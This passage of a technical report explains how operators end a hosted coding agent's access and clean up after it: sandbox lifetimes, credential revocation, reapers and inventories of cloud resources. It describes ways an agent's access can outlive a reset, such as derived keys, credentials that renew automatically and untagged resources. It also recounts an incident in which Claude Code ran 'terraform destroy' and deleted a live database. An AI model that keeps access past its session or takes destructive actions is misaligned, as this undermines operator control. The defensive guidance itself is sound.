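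Human review before the change enters the main version of the code would normally catch this, but the platform may not enforce that review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* said that an agent could push changes only to the session's current working branch, a separate line of changes. By November, Anthropic said that its proxy doesn't limit which branches an agent can update, and told users to set branch protection on GitHub instead. An operator who relied on the July rule would now need to check those settings.

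### Credentials inside and outside the sandbox

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any credentials available in its environment. If the code sends a key to another computer, destroying the sandbox deletes only the copy in the sandbox. Keeping the key out of the sandbox from the start is safest.

Anthropic does this with network secrets, which it added after July 2026. The user stores a key outside the virtual machine and lists the websites that may receive it. When the agent sends a request to one of those websites, a proxy adds the key after the request has left the machine, so the agent can use the key without being able to read it. OpenAI's Agents API also offers vault credentials, whose real values stay outside the sandbox.

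A proxy doesn't limit what the agent asks the service to do. If the stored key has permission to create other keys, the agent can request a new one, and the service will send it back into the sandbox. The new key is a derived credential (one obtained by using another), and deleting the original key from the proxy may not disable the new one.

Many credentials still enter the sandbox as environment variables, which are named values that programs can read. If a user removes a variable from the settings in Claude Code on the web, a running session keeps the old value until its machine resumes after a pause or Anthropic rebuilds the machine. The user can't force a pause.

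Codex keeps variables for the whole task, but it makes secrets available only to setup scripts and removes them before the agent starts. This protects a secret only if the setup script hasn't saved it somewhere the agent can read, such as a configuration file.

Cursor passes its stored secrets to the machine as environment variables. Users can mark a secret so that Cursor removes its value from transcripts, tool output and code changes, which keeps it away from the model. Programs on the machine still receive the value.

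For access to Amazon's cloud, Cursor can instead use credentials that expire after one hour, so a copied credential soon stops working. But each time an agent wakes, Cursor replaces any credentials that are missing, invalid or within 15 minutes of expiring. To end the agent's access, the operator has to remove the permission that lets Cursor issue these credentials.

### What the agent created elsewhere

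A sandbox controls where an agent's code runs, but that code can affect anything its network access and credentials let it reach. Railway's agent machines, for example, come with a Railway command-line tool already signed in as the user. An agent could use it to create another service in the same account, and destroying the agent's machine wouldn't necessarily delete that service.

Sometimes the platform sets up the outside resource. In Cursor, a user can publish the agent's work through Vercel, a web hosting company. Later changes to the main branch then go live automatically, without the original sandbox. The user probably wanted the website, but someone has to know that it exists and will keep updating.

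Claude Code's auto-fix feature leaves a trigger outside the sandbox. When a user turns it on for a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), GitHub notifies Claude of failed tests and review comments, and Claude can respond by pushing a fix or posting a comment. Anthropic warns that Claude's comments may set off the customer's other automation, including tools that create cloud infrastructure. The user can disable the trigger by turning off auto-fix for the pull request or asking Claude to stop watching it.

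Archiving a cloud environment in Claude Code stops scheduled tasks tied to that environment from starting sessions in it. Sessions that are already running continue, and their network secrets remain attached. Anthropic advises deleting unwanted secrets before archiving.

### Four hosted services compared

The table compares Claude Code on the web, Cursor's cloud agents and OpenAI's two services. "Not stated" means the companies' descriptions of these environments don't give an answer, so a service may still have the feature. The Codex details are the oldest and may have changed since June.

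| | Codex cloud (June 2026) | OpenAI Agents API (October 2026) | Claude Code on the web (November 2026) | Cursor cloud agents (September and October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What ends a sandbox? | Not stated | A request to delete the session, or expiry | Anthropic reclaims it some time after an idle pause | Cursor hibernates it when idle, then deletes it |
| Default and maximum lifetime | Not stated; cached state lasts up to 12 hours | May expire after one hour without activity or keep-alives; maximum not stated | Pauses after a few idle minutes; maximum not stated | Length of idle timers and maximum not stated |
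| What happens to processes? | Not stated | Closing the event stream doesn't cancel the task; deleting the sandbox ends its processes | Claude Code restarts after a pause, but the fate of other processes is not stated; all end when Anthropic reclaims the machine | Effect of hibernation not stated; deletion ends them |
| What happens to the disk? | Setup state stays in the cache; deletion of the task's own disk not stated | Workspace files last as long as the sandbox; published copies of output files outlast it | Files survive a pause; a reclaimed session gets a fresh machine | Snapshots remain until 90 days pass without use |
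| How do credentials arrive and leave? | Secrets disappear before the agent starts; variables stay for the task | Vault credentials stay outside; programs can read variables; removal not stated | Network secrets stay outside and work until the user deletes them; programs can read variables | Stored secrets enter as variables and remain stored until removed; hourly Amazon credentials renew on waking |
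| Does the service track outside resources? | Shows changed files; cloud resources not stated | Not stated | Links commits and pull requests to the session; cloud resources not stated | Records pull requests, output files and sign-ins to MCP servers; cloud resources not stated |

The tracking in the last row covers only part of what an agent can create. Claude Code adds a session link to its commits (saved code changes) and pull requests, unless someone turns this off. Cursor records events such as pull requests and sign-ins to tool servers. These records would help an operator find code the agent changed. A sign-in record shows that the agent gained access to a service, but not what it created there.

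### Reapers for abandoned sandboxes

A developer who builds a harness on rented sandboxes has to decide what to do with a sandbox when its user closes the browser and never returns. One option is a reaper, a scheduled program that finds and deletes abandoned sandboxes.

TanStack's *Reaping & Retention* (August 2026) explains how this works in TanStack's open-source tools for building AI applications. An agent can keep working after its user disconnects, which TanStack calls a detached run. The developer sets a time limit for such runs, and the reaper makes regular sweeps:

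1. It asks the application's database for all detached runs and takes up to 25 of them by default.
2. If a run has passed the time limit, the reaper cancels it and destroys its sandbox.
3. If the run is still within the limit, the reaper checks the end of a log inside the sandbox for a mark showing that the agent has finished.
4. If the agent has finished, the reaper saves the conversation and then destroys the sandbox. If the agent is still working, or the log can't be read, it leaves the run alone.

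TanStack supplies the function that performs a sweep, but developers have to schedule it themselves because a timer inside the library wouldn't work properly on serverless platforms, which run code only when a request or scheduled event arrives. The software doesn't warn them if they haven't set up a schedule. Without one, the time limit has no effect, abandoned agents can keep using paid model tokens, and their sandboxes keep costing money.

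The schedule also affects how long an abandoned agent can run. With a 30-minute limit and a sweep every 30 minutes, an agent that reaches its limit just after a sweep can continue for almost an hour after the user leaves. A sweep every minute reduces this to about 31 minutes. A backlog adds time. If 200 runs expire together and each sweep handles 25, it takes at least eight sweeps to reach them all.

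A failed deletion is harder to deal with because the reaper marks the run as finished before it tries to destroy the sandbox, so later sweeps skip that run. The reaper also deletes its record of the sandbox even if the attempt fails. TanStack chose this because keeping a record of a sandbox that no longer exists would break the user's next request. That is reasonable for an ordinary chat application but not for a security reset, because the sandbox may still be running and the application has lost its record of where to find it. The error from the failed attempt is the only notice, so the operator needs an alert for it.

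The reaper also can't find a sandbox if someone deletes the run's record before a sweep, because it relies on the application's records and can't list sandboxes directly. TanStack recommends an idle timeout at the sandbox company as a backstop. E2B's example shows why the operator should check that this timeout deletes the sandbox instead of pausing it. If the sandbox company provides a list of running machines, the operator could also compare it with the application's records to find any that the reaper missed.

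### Gaps the services share

None of the four hosted services in the table gives a maximum lifetime for a sandbox, and their documentation doesn't explain how a customer can confirm that the machine and every copy of its disk are gone. OpenAI's Agents API, for example, lists three environment statuses (provisioning, connected and failed), none of which means deleted.

The largest gap the four platforms share is in cleaning up resources outside the sandbox. None describes a way to list the cloud machines, keys and webhooks that an agent has created with the customer's credentials, or to delete them with the session. This is partly because the platform often can't see them, since a request to create a key at another company may look like any other encrypted web traffic.

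Destroying the sandbox first can make these resources harder to find. Terraform, a widely used tool for creating cloud resources, lists what it has created in a file, which it stores in the working folder by default. If the shop's agent had rented its virtual machine with Terraform, deleting the sandbox would have deleted that list while the machine kept running. The operator should copy such files before destroying the sandbox, or have the agent's tools store them elsewhere.

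## How are an agent's credentials revoked, and when do they stop working?

At noon the shop's agent leaves behind three ways into the cloud account: the one-hour token from 11:40, the permanent key from 11:50 and the identity of the rented virtual machine. Destroying the sandbox may delete the credentials stored there, but the cloud company will still accept any copy kept elsewhere. To end the access, the operator has to make the company refuse each credential, and how quickly that takes effect depends on how the company checks it.

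Copies of these credentials matter because most are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who has them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) notes that coding agents usually inherit such secrets from the developer's computer, where any program the agent starts can also read them.

### Tokens that a service looks up and tokens that it checks itself

Agents get much of their access through OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask a user to let one application access their account in another. Once the user agrees, an authorization server issues tokens to the first application, which sends an access token with each request to the service that holds the user's data. The application may also have a refresh token, which usually lasts longer and lets it get new access tokens without asking the user again.

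*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two common designs for access tokens. In one, the token is only a reference to a record on the authorization server. Each time a program presents the token, the service checks with the authorization server to find out what the token permits. The authorization server revokes the token by removing the record, and the next request fails.

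In the other design, the token itself contains the permissions and an expiry time, and the authorization server signs it. The service checks the signature with a key it already has and compares the expiry time with the clock. It doesn't contact the authorization server, so requests are faster and still work if that server is down. But the service also doesn't find out about a revocation. If the shop's token were of this design, it could pass the check at 12:30 even though the operator had revoked it at noon. (A thief with the signing key could also make new tokens that pass.)

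A service can combine the two by checking signatures locally and regularly downloading a list of revoked tokens. A revoked token then works until the next download. Caching can also delay revocation for tokens that the service looks up. If the service caches each result for five minutes, a revoked token can work for up to five more minutes.

Some systems cache permission for much longer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six government cyber security agencies published in May 2026, describes a hypothetical customer support system that checks a third-party component's permissions only at start-up. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on that check to reach account functions that should require a new one every time.

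The safest way to find out how a service treats a revoked token is to create a spare token, revoke it and keep using it until the service rejects it. An operator can't reliably tell this from a token's appearance.

### Revoking a token through OAuth

Under the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, a program revokes a token by sending it to a special address on the authorization server, along with proof of the program's identity. The server checks that it issued the token to that program and then invalidates the token. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

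Under the standard, a server that revokes an access token may leave the refresh token working, and a leftover program could then exchange it for a new access token straight away. It is therefore better to revoke the refresh token. A server that can revoke access tokens should then also cancel every access token based on the same user approval. If it can't, the existing access tokens last until they expire.

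The standard is meant for programs that revoke their own tokens when they no longer need them, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an application. Lodderstedt and colleagues don't present it as a general defence against theft. It also fits poorly with a reset, because the revocation request has to contain the token. If the only copy was in the sandbox, the operator can't send the request after destroying the sandbox. The harness should keep a copy elsewhere, or the operator should revoke the tokens before destroying the sandbox.

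The operator may also not know the program's identity. The Model Context Protocol has let programs register themselves automatically. South (2025) criticises this in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, because it creates large numbers of programs with no link to a responsible person or organisation. If the agent registered itself this way, the operator needs the registration details as well as the token.

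A success reply doesn't prove that the server revoked the token. The server returns the same code (200) when it doesn't recognise a token, since an unrecognised token shouldn't work anyway. A reset script that cuts off the last character of a token would therefore report success while the real token kept working. Lodderstedt and colleagues also allow for a delay before the revocation reaches all of the company's servers. If the server returns code 503, the script has to treat the token as still existing and try again later.

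*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require the tokens themselves. A security tool or a company's login service names a user, and the authorization server must revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. This suits a reset much better, because the operator doesn't need a list of the tokens the agent obtained.

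But the draft recommends cancelling access tokens without requiring it, because cancellation may be impossible when services check the tokens locally. Its success reply means only that revocation has begun. A server can also send a separate notice when revocation is complete, but it doesn't have to. An operator who needs proof that the sessions have ended should choose a service that sends this notice.

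The method also revokes everything belonging to one user. If the shop's agent worked through its owner's account, the request would log the owner out on every device, so the method works better if each agent has its own account. The proposal is not a formal standard, and Parecki's latest version expired in August 2026, so operators can't assume a service supports it.

### Telling other services that a session has ended

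A company may let employees and agents sign in to dozens of outside services through one login service, called an identity provider. Ending a session at the identity provider doesn't by itself end the sessions opened through it at those services. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to notify the services that the session has ended. The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced the final version in September 2025, along with two standards that define the messages.

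*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages most useful for a reset. A "session revoked" message can identify one session, or it can give a combination such as a user and a device and apply to every matching session. The standard covers "human or robotic users", so an agent's account can be the subject of these messages.

In the shop's case, the operator would end the agent's session at the identity provider, which would send a message to each connected service. A service that had opened a separate session for the agent could then close that session. It could also refuse a signed token that it would otherwise accept until 12:40, if it matched the message to that token.

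Other messages could help find credentials. A "credential change" message reports that someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential. If the cloud company sent one when the agent created the permanent key at 11:50, the operator would have a record of the key before the reset. API keys aren't among the credential types the standard lists, but a sender and receiver can agree to add them. A receiver can also use messages about new sessions and sessions still in use to build a list of live sessions.

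All this works only if both companies take part. The standard gives a service the information it needs to cut off access, but a payment company that doesn't receive the messages won't learn that the agent's session has ended. South also describes OpenID Provider Commands, a newer protocol in which the identity provider sends a service a direct command such as "Unauthorize" to end a particular account's session. This protocol also works only if the service supports it.

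### How cloud companies refuse old sessions

In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program can take on a role, which is a set of permissions, and receive temporary credentials for a session. AWS checks the role's permissions at every request, so an operator can stop the session by changing those permissions, but can't delete the credentials themselves.

The AWS command for revoking a role's active sessions adds a rule to the role that denies every action if AWS issued the session's token before a cut-off time. A denial overrides any permission, so old sessions can do almost nothing even though their credentials haven't expired. AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds into the future because the change takes time to spread through Amazon's systems.

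Sessions issued after the cut-off still work, so legitimate programs can sign in again and continue. However, a leftover process or resource that is allowed to take on the role can also get a new session. The operator should therefore remove the leftover's permission to take on the role first, and then refuse the old sessions. In the opposite order, the leftover could get a new session between the two steps. The cut-off also affects every other program using the role, so it can interrupt work unrelated to the agent.

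On Google Cloud, too, deleting a service account's key doesn't revoke the short-lived tokens already obtained with it. To stop those tokens from working, the operator has to disable or delete the service account, or remove its permissions. This is less selective than Amazon's method because it also stops new sessions.

In Microsoft's Azure, access tokens normally last between 60 and 90 minutes, and revoking a user's refresh tokens doesn't cancel access tokens already issued. Some services support continuous access evaluation, which lets them react to events such as a disabled account, usually within 15 minutes. Microsoft allows access tokens for these services to last up to 28 hours. These longer-lived tokens can be safer because the service no longer relies on expiry to end access.

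That protection doesn't cover managed identities, which programs on Azure's virtual machines use to sign in. Their tokens can last about 24 hours, and the operator can't force an early refresh. Removing the identity's permissions can end access sooner if the service looks them up at each request.

### The shop's credentials at noon

Suppose the shop uses AWS, and the operator revokes the sessions of the agent's role at 12:00.

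| Credential | When would it expire by itself? | Does it work after the noon revocation? | What else does the operator have to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token from 11:40 | 12:40 | No, once the change has spread | Stop leftovers from taking on the role again |
| Permanent key from 11:50 | Never | Yes | Delete the key and stop any sessions obtained with it |
| Virtual machine's own identity | Each credential expires, but the machine gets new ones | Yes | Remove the machine's role or its permissions, and stop the machine |

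The revocation stops the token up to forty minutes before it would have expired. The key the agent created with that token still works, because it belongs to a separate service account and AWS doesn't check whether the session that created a key is still valid. Adding the same time rule to the service account wouldn't stop the key either, because a permanent key has no token issue time to compare with the cut-off.

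The virtual machine has its own role. A cut-off on that role would block the credentials the machine has at noon, but AWS regularly supplies new ones while the machine runs, and the cut-off doesn't block those because they were issued later. The operator therefore has to take away the role's permissions or remove the role from the machine. Removing the role doesn't cancel credentials that a program has already copied elsewhere, so the operator should apply the cut-off as well.

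A temporary session can outlast the permanent key used to request it. If a leftover program uses the key at 12:10 to request a session, which AWS can issue for 12 hours, and the operator finds and deletes the key at 12:15, the session can continue until 00:10. To end it sooner, the operator also has to deny permissions to the service account.

In practice, an operator has to find and revoke every derived credential separately, unless the company that issued it promises to cancel it along with the original. Some OAuth servers do cancel access tokens when they revoke the refresh token. Most services don't promise this for keys, and none can promise it for credentials that another company issued.

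Agents that pass work to other agents make these chains longer. South compares two ways to give a helper agent a weaker credential. In OAuth token exchange, the first agent asks an authorization server for the weaker credential. The request takes time, but the server can record which credential came from which. With formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the first agent can create the weaker credential without contacting anyone.

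In the second case, the issuer may not know that the helper's token exists. If the user then revokes the first agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to pass that revocation down the chain. South calls revocation in these systems "largely unsolved". The offline formats have an advantage when agents work across many organisations, but for a complete reset, a central server's record is worth the extra delay.

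### How long exposed keys remain usable

A forgotten permanent key matters more because the figures Ganesan collects give little reason to expect that owners usually find and revoke exposed keys quickly. A 2026 survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid when checked.

The survey figure can't be used to calculate an average time to revocation. It doesn't show how long the working secrets had been exposed, or whether owners revoked the other 91%, some of which may have expired or never worked. But the 2,117 working secrets in public files show that exposure alone doesn't reliably lead to revocation, and a key that only a leftover program holds is less likely to attract attention.

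Permanent keys are also common in agent tools. A separate study that Ganesan cites found that 53% of 5,205 open-source MCP servers relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, while 8.5% used OAuth. Some personal access tokens have an expiry date, so not all of the 53% use permanent credentials. Fixed keys and personal access tokens are still poorly suited to a reset that relies on credentials expiring on their own.

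### What short-lived credentials can limit

If a credential can't be renewed or used to create another, its remaining exposure is easy to limit:

exposure after the reset = the shorter of its remaining life and its revocation delay

The revocation delay starts at the reset and includes the time it takes to find the credential, send the request and wait for every service to apply it. If the reset happens at noon, the token issued at 11:40 has 40 minutes left. If the operator takes five minutes to find it and the revocation takes one minute to reach every service, the token works for six minutes after the reset. If nobody finds it, it works for the full 40 minutes.

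The permanent key never expires, so it has to be found before it can be revoked. This is the strongest argument for short-lived credentials. A reset that misses one can still become complete later, when the credential expires.

Workload identity is one way to replace permanent keys. A system that controls the machines checks which program is running and gives it a short-lived proof of identity to present to other services, so the developer doesn't have to put a permanent key in the program. South describes SPIFFE, a standard for such identities, and SPIRE, software that issues and replaces them automatically. The method works best within one organisation, because the issuer needs to know and control the infrastructure where the program runs, and an outside company can't see the agent's machine in this way.

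HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing and issuing secrets, can create a new database account with its own password when an agent needs a database. It attaches a lease, which is a time limit, and deletes the account when the lease ends or the operator revokes it. Vault also records which of its own tokens was used to request each lease. Revoking that token normally revokes its leases and the tokens created under it, so the operator doesn't have to search for them one by one.

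Vault can only revoke credentials that it issued and is able to cancel. If the agent uses its temporary database account to create another account, Vault has no lease for the new account and can't revoke it. If Vault obtains a temporary AWS session for the agent, revoking the lease doesn't cancel the session, because AWS has no command for deleting it. If the database is unreachable when a lease ends, Vault can't delete the account until the connection works again. The operator should check for failed revocations before treating the leases as closed.

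### Renewal and the power to create keys

Short-lived credentials need renewal if a task takes longer than they last. Suppose a controller outside the shop's sandbox issues credentials that last 15 minutes and replaces them every 10 minutes. If the controller stops issuing them at noon, the last one expires by 12:15, even if the operator doesn't know which program has it.

This works only if the controller stops renewing credentials for the old session. If it issues a new credential to any program in the sandbox that requests one, the forgotten web server can keep getting new ones. The virtual machine's identity and Cursor's hourly Amazon credentials have the same problem, because AWS and Cursor renew them automatically. Each credential still expires after 15 minutes or an hour, but that doesn't limit how long the access lasts.

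An agent's access can outlast its OAuth access token, because a refresh token can be used to get a new one. A server usually sends a program the access token's lifetime, but may not send the expiry time of the refresh token or the user's approval. The IETF draft standard *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* would let the server send both times. The operator could then see that an access token lasting ten minutes belongs to an approval lasting a year. The operator would still have to revoke the refresh token to stop the program from renewing its access.

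Permission to create keys can also extend access past the limit. If the shop's 11:40 token works for one more minute after the noon reset, a program can use that minute to create another permanent key, which will keep working after the token stops. The operator should first remove permission to create credentials, wait for that change to take effect and for any running calls to finish, and then make the final list of keys.

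South also recommends limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. An expiry time is a weak limit on a program that works quickly. At ten requests a second, an agent can make 24,000 requests with a token that has 40 minutes left, whereas a use limit could cap it at 20. The service has to count uses centrally to enforce such a limit. The limit also has to account for what each request can do, because one request is enough to create a permanent key.

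### Keeping the secret in a proxy

When a service offers only permanent keys, a proxy can let an operator quickly cut off an agent's access. A harness can keep the key in the proxy, as Anthropic does with its network secrets, and give each session separate permission to use it. At the reset, the operator turns off the session's permission, and the proxy stops adding the key to the agent's requests. The key can stay valid for other agents because this agent never had a copy.

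This effectively turns a permanent key into a credential that the proxy looks up at each use. South describes a similar gateway for older services. The agent sends the gateway a detailed identity token, which the gateway exchanges for the simple API key that the service expects. The gateway can then record both the agent and the person it works for, although the service may receive only the key.

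Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a system should check at each tool call whether an agent may act, instead of relying on one broad credential from the start of the session. For a reset, this has the same benefit as Khan's fence, because the agent's next call fails even if its program is still running.

Ganesan objects that a secret hidden from the model by a proxy or vault is still a bearer token, so a thief who takes it from the proxy can use it anywhere. To keep the agent from obtaining a new key through the proxy, the operator can either remove the stored key's permission to create keys or have the proxy refuse such requests. Removing the permission is safer, because a proxy that blocks these requests has to recognise every way of asking the service for a new credential.

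Ganesan proposes replacing these bearer secrets with private keys that sign requests and never leave secure hardware. A service would issue short-lived tokens that work only with the agent's private key, so a copied token would be useless on another machine. If the identity provider ended the agent's session, a Shared Signals message would cause the keys to be destroyed. An agent would need permission to pass access to a helper, and the helper's access couldn't outlast the agent's.

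These features address several weaknesses of ordinary tokens, but Ganesan hasn't built a full implementation. Services would have to support the design, and older ones would still need an intermediary to supply ordinary tokens. For now, a proxy combined with narrow permissions is more practical.

### What the six-agency guidance asks for

The May 2026 guidance comes from the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency. It advises organisations to replace permanent secrets with credentials that "expire when the job is complete", to revoke extra permissions as soon as a subtask ends, and to issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.

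It is better for a credential to expire when the job ends than after a fixed period, but this is harder to achieve because most services can't detect when an agent has finished. Someone has to build a controller that detects the end of the job and cancels the credential or stops renewing it. The credential still needs a short time limit in case the controller fails.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want each agent to have its own identity and its own keys or certificates. They say organisations should keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. This could solve much of the problem with the permanent key from 11:50. The service would refuse that key from the start because nobody had registered it, so nobody would have to discover it.

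The registry only works if the service checks it. An organisation can require this of its own systems and perhaps of its cloud account, but the shop can't make the payment company check a list of approved keys. The agent must also be unable to edit the registry, because otherwise it could approve its own key.

The guidance tells organisations to stop agents from changing their own permissions. It also advises against delegating access without approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted access to whom. An operator could use that record to trace any access that came from the 11:40 token. The agencies also recommend checking identity and permission centrally at every request, which would prevent the cached decision in their customer support example.

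The guidance recommends these measures but doesn't report how well they work together in a real reset. It also sets no maximum credential lifetime or revocation deadline, so an operator could follow much of it and still not know how long an overlooked token would work. The operator should therefore write down both limits for each service the agent uses, and measure the revocation delay instead of assuming it is zero.

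### Ending access and removing the identity

Revoking an agent's credentials leaves its account in place, which is often what the operator wants. If the shop reset its agent only because the conversation had become too long, the next session could use new credentials with the same account and keep its name, permissions and approved connections.

An account left in place after a compromise can be dangerous, even if the agent's access has been revoked. South warns that the agent may still be registered with other services and trusted by them. A person or program that can issue credentials for the account could bring it back into use. Removing the identity, which South calls de-provisioning, means deleting the account and its permissions everywhere, so that no one can issue new credentials for it.

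A company can send such a deletion from its identity provider through the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), a standard that many businesses use to create and remove employees' accounts. South describes an experimental extension that treats an agent as a separate kind of account with an owner and group memberships. Deleting the agent would start its removal from the connected services, and Shared Signals messages could tell other organisations. The deletion has to reach every service, so the operator has to separately delete any account the agent has on a service that doesn't support these standards.

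The shop also has to decide whether to keep the service account that the permanent key belongs to. Deleting the key stops it from working, but another program with the right permissions can create a new one for the same account. If the nightly report still needs the account, the operator can keep it with fewer permissions and a new short-lived credential. Otherwise, deleting the account is safer. Deleting only the agent's own identity would leave the service account unchanged, because the cloud company treats them as separate identities.

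Before deleting either one, the operator should save its name and ID number to help trace what it created. Deleting an agent's identity may leave the resources it owns in place, and South's account of de-provisioning includes handing those over or shutting them down.

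## How are agent-created cloud resources recorded and deleted?

Revoking the shop's key and removing the virtual machine's permissions would leave the machine and the storage bucket in the cloud account, and the shop would keep paying for both. Deleting them is fairly easy if the operator knows they exist. To know this, the operator needs a resource inventory, a record kept outside the agent of everything the agent has created or had others create for it. Tags, the state file of a deployment tool, or a broker that creates resources for the agent can provide one. The operator can instead give each task its own cloud account and delete everything at once without a list.

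### Tags

A tag is a name and a value attached to a cloud resource, such as "session" and the agent's session number. If every resource has one, the operator can search for that number after the reset to find that session's resources. The agent might omit the tag, so the cloud company has to refuse requests to create resources without it.

AWS's *Enforce tagging consistency* explains that the basic rules in a tag policy check a tag's value if the request includes one, but allow a resource with no tags. To block untagged resources, the operator needs a service control policy, a separate kind of rule that limits what anyone in an account can do. AWS's *Validate and enforce required tags in CloudFormation, Terraform and Pulumi* (2025) announced a check for missing tags, but it covers only deployments through those three tools, so an agent can bypass it by renting a machine with a single command.

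Google Cloud can require tags on virtual machines, disks and networks, but not on storage buckets. It could therefore reject the shop's machine for having no tag and still accept the bucket without one. A tag on a Google project also applies to everything inside it, including the bucket, but it only distinguishes one session's resources from another's if each session has its own project.

Tag searches have gaps too. AWS's main tag search doesn't return users or roles, even if they have tags. The shop's permanent key belongs to a service account, which on AWS is a kind of user, so the search could find the machine and the bucket but not the key's owner. The search also returns an empty result for Auto Scaling groups, which keep a set number of machines running, and an operator could easily take that to mean there are none. Other items can't have tags at all, including user groups on AWS and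 some diagnostic settings on Microsoft's Azure.

Managed services create resources that the agent didn't explicitly request. An Auto Scaling group can pass its tags to the machines it starts, which keeps them in the inventory. However, AWS warns that tag rules may stop the group from adding machines if they are stricter for machines than for groups. The agent shouldn't have permission to change tags, because removing one would take the resource out of the search.

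### State files

Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool, records the resources it creates in a state file. A person or agent writes down the resources they want, and Terraform compares this description with the state file and makes any changes needed. The command "terraform destroy" deletes all the resources listed in the state file, in a suitable order.

Terraform's state file covers only what Terraform manages. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) explored four ways for agents to manage a cloud: programming libraries, typed commands, infrastructure as code and web pages. Of these, only infrastructure as code updates a state file. Human engineers work around infrastructure as code because, according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025), writing and deploying code for every trial is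 much more cumbersome than typing one command. An agent that works by trial and error has the same reason to skip it. Terraform can also record a cluster of machines without recording the disks and load balancers that the cluster later creates.

A state file can also list too much. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Grigorev, 2026) is a first-hand account of how Claude Code deleted the live system behind an online course platform. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the live system as missing and began to create everything again. Grigorev stopped it partway and told the agent to delete only the duplicates, which the agent started doing with AWS commands.

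Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live system. It then proposed "terraform destroy" as a cleaner method, and Grigorev let it continue. The command removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

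Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. In Grigorev's account, the missing state file caused only the duplicate resources. The deletion happened after the file was restored, because nobody checked what it listed before the agent ran the command. Grigorev had also put two projects into one Terraform setup, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. A state file is therefore safe to use for a reset only if the session has its own file.

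### A broker between the agent and the cloud

A broker is a program that holds the cloud credentials and creates resources when the agent requests them. It records each request, so the inventory doesn't depend on the agent adding a tag or choosing a particular tool.

*Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CloudWeaver, a broker-like layer still under development. CloudWeaver intercepts each request to the cloud provider and works out which resources it would affect. If the request doesn't conflict with other work, CloudWeaver records the change as under way, forwards the request and updates the record when the provider replies. Its records include each resource's owner, what it depends on, and who changed it and why. Each session sees only its own resources and any that others have shared with it.

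CloudWeaver also alerts an agent when another agent's plan conflicts with its own. Suppose one agent wants to delete a machine while another wants to replace it. The second agent deletes the machine first, so the first agent's request fails, but the first agent keeps retrying and eventually deletes the replacement. A reset script that retries failed deletions could likewise delete a machine that belongs to the next session. Without a layer like CloudWeaver, the script should identify machines by a unique ID where the cloud company provides one, because a replacement can have the same name.

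The test of CloudWeaver used only six resource-creating Azure operations from three sessions. Running them one at a time took 33 seconds. Running them together took 18 seconds, but Azure rejected one. CloudWeaver completed all six in just under 26 seconds. The test is reasonable early evidence that CloudWeaver can coordinate requests, but it doesn't show whether the system's records are complete enough to clean up a session.

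A broker should record a resource before creating it. If it crashed between creating a machine and recording it, the machine would be missing from the inventory. When the broker records first, a crash may leave an entry with no machine, which the operator can check. SAM, an open-source program that manages coding agents, has moved toward recording first. Its journal entry *Reservations Before Scheduling* describes recording what each task asked for and which machine it got. Another entry describes a scheduler bug that SAM fixed by claiming ownership before creating side effects.

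The broker misses anything the agent creates without going through it. If the shop's agent finds another cloud key on the computer, it can send requests directly to the cloud company. The broker may also miss resources that a managed service creates later, unless the broker regularly compares its records with the cloud company's list.

### A separate account for each task

Tags, state files and brokers all identify resources one at a time. If each task has its own AWS account or Google Cloud project, everything inside belongs to that task, tagged or not. Deleting the whole account or project is therefore the cleanest way to reset, because the cloud company also deletes resources missing from the inventory.

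Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* says a project becomes unusable as soon as someone shuts it down and then enters a 30-day recovery period. At the end of that period, Google Cloud signals its products to delete the project's resources and waits for each to confirm, repeating the signal if necessary. The project counts towards the customer's quota until then, and nobody can ever reuse its ID.

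Restoring a project within the 30-day recovery period may not bring back its Cloud Storage files, which may disappear after seven days. In *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project*, Arine reports restoring a project about two weeks after deleting it, having discovered that its bucket had been serving pictures over the web. Some resources came back, but the bucket did not. Until the recovery period ends, a person or program with permission to restore the project can also bring back resources the agent left behind, so the agent shouldn't have that permission.

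AWS takes longer to close an account. It says closure can take several hours to reach every region and service. Customers can reopen the account for 90 days, after which AWS deletes the remaining resources, except trails, which deliver logs of account activity. According to AWS's *CloseAccount*, the closing command can report success while the work is still in progress. A reset script has to wait until the account's status changes from PENDING_CLOSURE to SUSPENDED, and even then closure may not have reached every region.

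A limit on closures makes it impractical to use a separate account for each short task. In any 30 days, an organisation can close 250 of its member accounts or 20% of them, whichever is higher, up to 1,000. A small organisation running 20 agent tasks a day would need to close 600 accounts in that time, well over its limit. Each closed account also normally counts towards the organisation's total for 90 days. Google's projects are easier to use this way, although a quota still limits how many can await deletion.

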